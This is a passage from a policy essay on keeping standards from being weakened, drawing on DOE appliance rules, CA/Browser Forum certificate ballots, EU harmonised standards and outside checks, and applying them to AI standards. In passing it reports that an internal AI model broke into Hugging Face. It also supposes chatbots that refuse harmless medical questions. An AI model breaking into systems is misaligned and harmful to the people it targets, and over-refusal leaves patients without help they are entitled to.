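In May 2025 the Department of Energy announced that it would eliminate or reduce 47 regulations, most of them appliance standards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025), the department argued that the no-weakening rule protects only the levels Congress wrote into law, so the department could undo anything it had added itself. This argument conflicts with the 2004 ruling, which protected a standard the department had set. The department also argued that the rule covers only products the law names and does not apply to some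 limits on water use. The argument about water is stronger, since another appeals court has doubted that the department may regulate dishwashers' water use at all.

Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) adds that courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law merely because it is reasonable. A group of states and cities filed objections in July 2025, according to *Coalition of U.S. States and Cities Lays Groundwork for Legal Challenge*, an article by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. Some manufacturers' associations also raised concerns. Companies that have already redesigned their products may lose money when a standard is rolled back, which gives them a reason to defend it.

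Other routes avoided the legal question, because Congress can repeal rules that the department may not weaken. *A Year After DOE's Efficiency Rollback, Four Rules Are Gone for Good* (Solano, 2026) reports that the department postponed seven efficiency rules in February 2025 and that the president signed resolutions striking down four of them in May. The procedure Congress used also restricts the department from reissuing a repealed rule, which locks in the weaker position.

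The 2004 ruling created a new gap by making publication the trigger. A department official signed a rule on electric motors and released it to the public, but the department never published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Utility Dive quotes the efficiency advocate Andrew deLaski as saying that manufacturers and utilities had supported the rule.

A government can also leave a standard unchanged but stop enforcing it. In March 2026 the department went to court to collect a penalty from the air-conditioner maker Friedrich. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond found no public evidence that the administration had begun any other enforcement action under the law in the previous fourteen months.

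In July 2026 the Department of Energy proposed rewriting the procedure it uses to set standards. The department's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) presents this as a way to make future rules protect affordability and consumer choice. A no-weakening rule does not require anyone to make standards stricter, so a procedure that makes new standards harder to adopt could leave protection unchanged for years.

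Despite these attempts, the rule has constrained the department, which has had to look for legal arguments, help from Congress and administrative delay because it could not simply publish lower numbers. A private standards body has no Congress above it, but its own board can repeal the rule. The body should therefore require a larger majority to change the rule than to change the standard, along with a long notice period.

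### Errors, strict first editions and exceptions

The strongest practical objection to a no-weakening rule is that it locks in mistakes. The appliance law allows some of them to be corrected by giving affected parties 60 days to ask a court to review a standard. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld several states' challenge to the 2024 standard for stoves. NEFI's *Court Of Appeals Overturns Biden DOE Rule On Appliances* (2026), from an energy trade association, attributes the result to the department's failure to follow the proper comment procedure. A court can therefore remove a badly made strict rule without weakening the rule against backsliding, but this does not help if the error becomes apparent five years later.

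The rule may also discourage strict first editions, because a committee member who cannot reverse a vote has a reason to choose a more lenient number. It is unclear from the appliance record whether this happens often. In 2001 the department chose 13, which was stricter than the 12 it had proposed, although it knew the rule applied. That decision was seven years late, but the department had missed deadlines before the rule existed, and Congress had halted new standards for part of those seven years.

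Both objections matter more for AI. An air conditioner's efficiency means roughly the same thing in 2026 as it did in 2006, but a test for dangerous capabilities may be useless within two years. Suppose a standard requires a chatbot to refuse 95 percent of the prompts in a test, and researchers then discover that a tenth of the prompts are harmless medical questions. Keeping the requirement would favor chatbots that refuse to answer patients' questions.

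An AI standards body should therefore protect the level of safety for each type of risk instead of the wording of each clause. A new edition could not weaken protection against biological weapons in exchange for better record-keeping, even if its overall score improved. Within that limit, three exceptions seem reasonable.

- A committee may replace a requirement with one shown to be at least as protective. The proposer must score the same stored cases under both versions, and someone outside the committee must check the result. In the medical example, chatbots that failed on the genuinely dangerous prompts should still fail.
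- A new requirement may have a trial period before the rule protects it. The first edition must fix the end date, because otherwise the body could keep extending the trial, much as the department tried to do with its reconsiderations.
- A committee may drop a requirement that protects nobody if it publishes the evidence and most of the public-interest members agree.

Changes to a test need the same check. Under the appliance law, when a new test procedure changes a product's measured efficiency, the department must adjust the standard to match. An AI standards body could copy this rule almost word for word.

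### An order of adoption for a small body

An AI standards body with a few staff members cannot adopt every rule at once, so the order below starts with rules that take few resources and rules that later ones depend on.

1. Require members to disclose employers, clients and funders, and publish the list. It takes a form and a web page, and no cap on seats can work without it.
2. Fix the scope, the voting rule and the date on which membership closes before each ballot. These cost nothing, and companies will accept them most easily before there is a draft to fight over.
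3. Apply one combined cap to assessed parties and those they pay, with a limit per employer. If there are too few volunteers for a balanced committee, the body could instead send drafts to a balanced list of interested organisations and ask each for a vote. The laboratory that handles information technology at NIST uses a canvass of this kind, as NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) describes. Whoever draws up the list then has most of the power, so the body should publish it and let outsiders propose names.
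4. Publish comments, with one reasoned answer to each main objection. This takes the most staff time of the first four steps, but it gives appeals and later revisions a record to work from.
5. Write the no-weakening rule into the first edition, with its exceptions and the end date of any trial period. It comes after the comment rule because deciding whether a replacement is equally protective requires evidence on the public record. The body should start storing test results at the same time, since it cannot recreate them later.
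6. Set up a single appeal to an unpaid outside reviewer. Few people will appeal before the body has published anything, so this can wait until the first final draft.
7. Reserve and fund public-interest seats. This comes last only because of the cost, and any grant that is independent of developers should go here first. Until then, the body can refuse to hold a vote on any loosening unless at least 5 public-interest members out of 12 take part. Companies that want a requirement relaxed would then have a reason to help find those members, though they should have no say in choosing them.

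## Adding checks from outside the standards body

Rules on seats, comments and appeals govern how a committee uses evidence but do not provide more of it, so even a well-balanced AI committee may have to vote on test results that only the assessed parties could produce.

An outside check needs information about the products, independence from the companies that make them, and the power to act without those companies' consent. Most outsiders who watch AI standards lack at least one of these. METR saw Anthropic's unpublished figures but could not delay a model. The European Ombudsman was independent but had no authority over CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but only about a dozen of its officials reviewed the AI drafts. Web browser makers had all three in 2020, when one of them overruled the companies that issue website certificates.

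### How Apple overruled a ballot

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate from an issuer, a company that has checked who controls the site's domain name. If the browser doesn't trust the issuer, it warns visitors away. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each decide which issuers to trust, and in practice an issuer needs approval from all four, as the blog Educated Guesswork explains.

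Certificate issuers and browser makers write their shared rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body where the two groups vote separately. A change needs two-thirds of the issuers' votes and a majority of the browser makers' votes, not counting abstentions. The issuers are the assessed parties, and they can block a proposal if more than a third of those voting oppose it.

One of the rules limits how long a certificate may last. The limit started at 60 months and had come down to about three years when a proposal for one year failed in February 2017. The Forum then agreed on 825 days, as Helme recounts in *Ballot SC22 reduce certificate lifetimes*. The facts in a long-lived certificate can stop being true before it expires. For example, someone who sells a domain name may still hold a valid certificate for it and could impersonate the new owner. An issuer could also use a domain check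 up to 825 days old to issue a certificate lasting another 825 days, so a mistake could last four and a half years.

In 2019, browser makers tried again for a limit of about a year, and the vote started the sequence below. The vote counts come from the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), *Ballot SC031* (2020) and *Ballot SC081v3* (2025).

| Ballot | Proposal | Issuers: yes, no, abstain | Browser makers: yes, no, abstain | Result |
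|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Cut the limit from 825 to 398 days | 11, 20, 2 | 7, 0, 0 | Failed |
| July 2020 | Add the browser makers' own rules, including 398 days, to the shared standard | 15, 4, 1 | 5, 0, 1 | Passed |
| April 2025 | Cut the limit in stages from 398 to 47 days | 25, 0, 5 | 4, 0, 0 | Passed |

The 2019 proposal needed yes votes from 21 of the 31 issuers that voted yes or no, and it got 11. Chris Bailey of the issuer Entrust Datacard gave his company's reasons for opposing it in an email to the Forum, *Ballot SC22* (Bailey, 2019). He wrote that three issuers had surveyed their customers, and 82 percent of the 3,850 that replied opposed the change. Most of those customers replaced their certificates by hand, so a shorter limit meant more work. He also complained that the proposers had provided no comprehensive security analysis, and he suggested a special committee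 that would include website owners.

In February 2020, without waiting for another vote, Apple's representative told a Forum meeting in Bratislava that Apple would enforce the 398-day limit itself for certificates issued from 1 September. Google's representative supported the move, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava, Slovakia, 19-20 February 2020* (2020). Apple's products would reject longer certificates. Apple would also treat issuing one as a breach of its policy, with penalties that could include no longer trusting the issuer, according to an email thread, *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F*. Safari had only about 18 percent of the browser market, by the estimate in Helme's *Certificate lifetime capped to 1 year from Sep 2020*, but that was enough to make the limit effective because few website owners would buy a certificate that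 failed for nearly one visitor in five.

Five months later the Forum wrote the limit into its own standard. Of the 20 issuers that had voted no in 2019, seven now voted yes, four voted no again, one abstained and eight did not vote. The ballot contained many other rules, so a yes vote does not show that an issuer supported the limit. The issuer HARICA voted yes but called the limit controversial in *Ballot SC31v3* (2020). Voting no would no longer have kept longer certificates usable. A single rulebook also spared issuers from having to work out the strictest combination of several browser makers' policies.

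The browser makers did not depend on issuers to report breaches. Since 2018 the major browsers have required issuers to record every certificate in public logs (Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues, 2025, *EU Policies Meet Global Practices*). When GoDaddy issued some certificates that exceeded the new limit, Ryan Sleevi, who had proposed the 2019 ballot for Google, reported the breach and linked to one of the certificates (Sleevi, in *GoDaddy*).

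In 2025 no issuer voted against a much larger cut to the limit on certificate lifetimes. Six of the 2019 opponents voted yes and three abstained. One abstainer, TWCA, considered 47 days too drastic, according to *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, a blog post from the software vendor AppViewX. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. By then issuers will be able to reuse a domain check for only 10 days, so an error in one could last at most 57 days.

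Apple's 2020 decision probably explains much of this change, since issuers had learned that a browser maker could impose a limit anyway. It may also have helped that the 2025 proposal gave companies four years to adjust, and that more of them could replace certificates automatically by then.

### The browser makers' own interests

Browser makers also have commercial interests. European Signature Dialog (2023), which lobbies for European certificate providers, complained that browser makers issue certificates too and so compete with the companies they judge. Google does run a certificate issuer. Dikshit and colleagues note that companies govern web certificates outside any specific regulatory framework, so an issuer that loses a browser's trust has no regulator to appeal to.

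The EU limited the browser makers' discretion by law. A 2024 regulation requires browsers to recognise certificates from government-supervised providers and to display the website owner's identity. More than 500 scientists signed an open letter against a draft, warning of harm to internet security. Dikshit and colleagues interviewed 15 experts, including supporters and critics, and concluded that many of the arguments on both sides depended on how the rule would work in practice.

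The browser makers also did little of the extra work. Shorter-lived certificates protect their users, but website owners, who have no vote in the Forum, have to renew them more often. An outsider who does none of the extra work can push a standard past the point where more protection is worth it. The 2025 ballot lists the benefits at length but does not estimate what the renewals will cost. The case is therefore good evidence that an outsider can make a standard stricter against the assessed parties' wishes, but much weaker evidence that the outsider will choose the right level.

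Apple's method would be hard to copy in AI. A website has to work in every major browser, so the strictest browser maker sets the limit for everyone. If one cloud provider refused to host models that failed a safety standard, an AI developer could usually move to another. The largest cloud providers also have a stake in the models they would be judging. The closest equivalent to Apple is a government whose market no large developer will give up.

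### European powers over a finished standard

The EU has such a market, and its law gives public authorities three ways to act on a harmonised standard. The European Commission's *Verification of conditions for the publication of references of harmonised standards* (2016) describes the first, a check the Commission makes before it cites a standard.

The European Commission often rejects standards. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022) counts 1,009 new standards, including corrections and amendments, that the European standards bodies delivered from 2018 to 2020. By December 2021 the Commission had cited 576 of them and rejected 371, more than a third. Consultants also assessed drafts for the Commission, and only 28 percent of their assessments were positive, mainly because the drafts did not fit EU law. That figure overstates the problem because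 consultants assess each standard two to four times and drafters can fix early faults. The report does not show how many of the rejected standards offered too little protection.

The consumer organisation ANEC wants a permanent team inside the Commission to replace the consultants, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. This would help with AI in particular, because the Commission could build its own expertise between revisions instead of looking for consultants who do not also work for developers.

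The second tool is a formal objection. Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, *Formal objections to harmonised standards*, a member state or the European Parliament can tell the Commission that a standard falls short of the law. The Commission consults experts and can then refuse, restrict or withdraw the standard's reference. A consumer group cannot object itself, so it has to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

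Governments rarely use this power. The European Commission's *Notification system* page lists 43 notices between June 2013 and December 2025, on products such as lawnmowers, toys, condoms and lifejackets, and none concerns AI. Ten of them, mostly about building products, appeared on a single day in December 2015. According to the Commission's 2022 report, an objection took 1,084 days on average. If a government had objected to EN 18286 on the day the Commission cited it in October 2026, an average case would end in October 2029. Companies could normally rely on the standard until then, and developers would have replaced their models several times.

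Common specifications are the third tool. Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write the technical rules itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not fit the request or do too little to protect fundamental rights. It can do so only where it has not already cited a harmonised standard for the same requirements. A company that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity, and one that does not must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

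The Commission has used common specifications mainly for medical devices, including certain high-risk blood tests, and has written none under the AI Act. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade board, lists ten EU laws that allow them and sixteen more to which the Commission has proposed adding them. The trade board worries that nobody has said who would take part in the drafting or how open it would be. The concern is fair, because officials might get their text from the same companies that dominate the committee. Common specifications may still be useful as a threat, since a company gains less from stalling a committee if the Commission can credibly write the rule itself. The Commission weakened that threat when it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any.

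In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one (Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). It aims to cut the average time to write a standard from six years to four, with firmer deadlines and clearer rules on common specifications (The Brussels Times (2026), *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*). It would also let other standards developers contribute and let companies use interim texts to support a claim of conformity. More contributors could bring in new expertise but could also make forum shopping easier. Using interim texts would save time but could give legal weight to wording that national bodies had not yet voted on. The proposal is not yet law, and on 3 December small-business groups were still asking for stronger representation (SBS (2026), *Joint position paper on the proposal for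 a New Standardisation Regulation*).

### Adopting a standard in part

American agencies can accept some clauses of a private standard and reject others. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopts the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code for reactor components subject to its own conditions. The Food and Drug Administration can recognise all or part of a medical device standard, and it already reviews medical software that uses AI. If a revision weakens one clause, an agency with this power can reject that clause and adopt the rest, so it does not have to choose between the loosened edition and an outdated one.

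The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 lets the Consumer Product Safety Commission block a private body's revisions to safety standards that the law has made compulsory for cots, pushchairs and similar products. A new edition becomes law after 180 days unless the Commission decides within 90 days that the revision does not improve safety, in which case the old edition stays in force.

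An overworked agency that does nothing therefore lets a looser edition through. An AI law could instead keep the old edition in force until an agency approves the new one, but then the same neglect would hold up stricter editions. The Department of Energy's late findings on the energy code suggest that this would happen often. As a compromise, the law could let new requirements take effect automatically and require approval only for deletions and relaxations, which the standards body would have to list.

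### Testers, insurers, courts and investigators

Outsiders without a regulator's powers can also put pressure on a standard. The table shows who could do so for AI in 2026.

| Check | Who could do it | What they can see | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | METR, the UK AI Security Institute | Public models, plus whatever a developer agrees to show | Donors; British taxpayers |
| Insurance | Insurers that cover AI products, such as those behind AIUC-1 | What applicants disclose, and later their claims | Companies, through premiums |
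| Lawsuits | Injured people, competitors, state attorneys general | Documents that a court orders a company to hand over | Claimants or their lawyers; state budgets |
| Incident investigation | No dedicated body; California's emergency office and the EU's AI Office receive some reports | Mostly what developers report | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers |

Car safety testers have influenced manufacturers without needing anyone's permission. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, buys cars from dealers and crashes them. In 2012 it added a test in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier, which the federal standard did not include. Eight of the first 11 cars tested received one of the two lowest ratings, and manufacturers redesigned their cars. The insurers had good reason to fund the tests because they also pay for crash injuries.

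An AI tester can buy access to a public chatbot in the same way, but it needs the developer's consent to test a version without the safety filters or a model that the developer uses only internally, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face. The developer can withdraw that consent after a bad result. A standard could fix this by requiring developers, as a condition of certification, to give a named tester access on agreed terms. If developers must also pay for the testing, they should pay into a common fund, so that no tester depends on the company it is judging.

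Insurers can act alone by refusing cover, but this matters only if the law or a customer requires the cover. Car insurers can learn which crashes injure people from decades of claims, while AI insurers have very few claims to learn from. For now, AI insurers are better placed to improve standards for common failures, such as a customer-service agent that leaks data, than for rare catastrophes. They could contribute most by giving revision committees anonymised claims data, which would show whether certified products fail less often than others.

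Courts can hold a company liable even if it followed its industry's lax standard. In the *T.J. Hooper* case in 1932, an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs carried them then, but the court said that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires. A developer that follows a weak AI standard could be held liable on the same reasoning. Courts can also force disclosure, which is how the public learned who wrote the cigarette test. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability covers software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Once they do, their courts can order a company to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, presume that the product was defective.

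Lawsuits come only after somebody has been hurt and can take years. They work poorly when the victim cannot trace the harm to a model, or when the damage is greater than everything the developer owns.

Accident investigators can act faster and do not need to find anyone at fault. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, has a good way of using manufacturers' expertise. Their engineers help establish the facts, because nobody else knows the aircraft as well, but take no part in writing the conclusions. The board cannot change a rule, but the aviation regulator must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days, which makes them hard to ignore.

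AI has no equivalent check. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI decided for itself which of its safety rules to change. A standards body could provide part of this check by agreeing in advance that a serious incident involving a certified system reopens the relevant clause, and that the committee must publish its response to the investigator's findings within a fixed time. An outsider should decide which incidents are serious, because a committee that did not want to revise the clause could call the incident minor.

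### Rival standards

A competing standard can also act as a check, as happened in forestry. Environmental groups, timber users and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993 to certify well-managed forests. It divides its votes equally between environmental, social and economic interests. The American timber industry's trade association responded in the mid-1990s with its own programme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative. Companies at first reported on themselves, but the programme later added outside audits and a separate board. In *Comparing forest certification schemes* (2010), the sociologist Christine Overdevest found that competition had raised the industry programme's requirements towards the FSC's.

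Environmental groups helped by publishing comparisons that showed buyers how the schemes differed, and campaigners helped by giving large buyers a reason to care. After protests at its stores, for example, Home Depot promised in 1999 to favour certified wood.

Rivalry also put pressure on the stricter scheme. The FSC at first required all the wood in a labelled product to come from certified forests, but later allowed labels on products that mixed in other wood. The change had a practical reason, since paper mills could not get enough certified pulp, but a scheme with no competitor could more easily have waited. Buyers can also stop distinguishing between schemes. Until 2016, FSC wood was the only certified timber that earned credit under the LEED rating for green buildings. That year, LEED opened a trial route that also accepted the industry programme.

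Competition between certification schemes tends to raise strictness when the buyer chooses the scheme and can see what each one requires. It tends to lower strictness when the assessed party chooses and every certificate earns the same reward, because the assessed party then picks the cheapest assessment. In 2026, AI is closer to the second case. A developer decides whether to seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an AIUC-1 certificate or neither, and few customers could explain the difference. A large buyer, such as a government or a bank, could counter this by having someone score the same models under each scheme and accepting only certificates from schemes that would have caught the failures it cares about.
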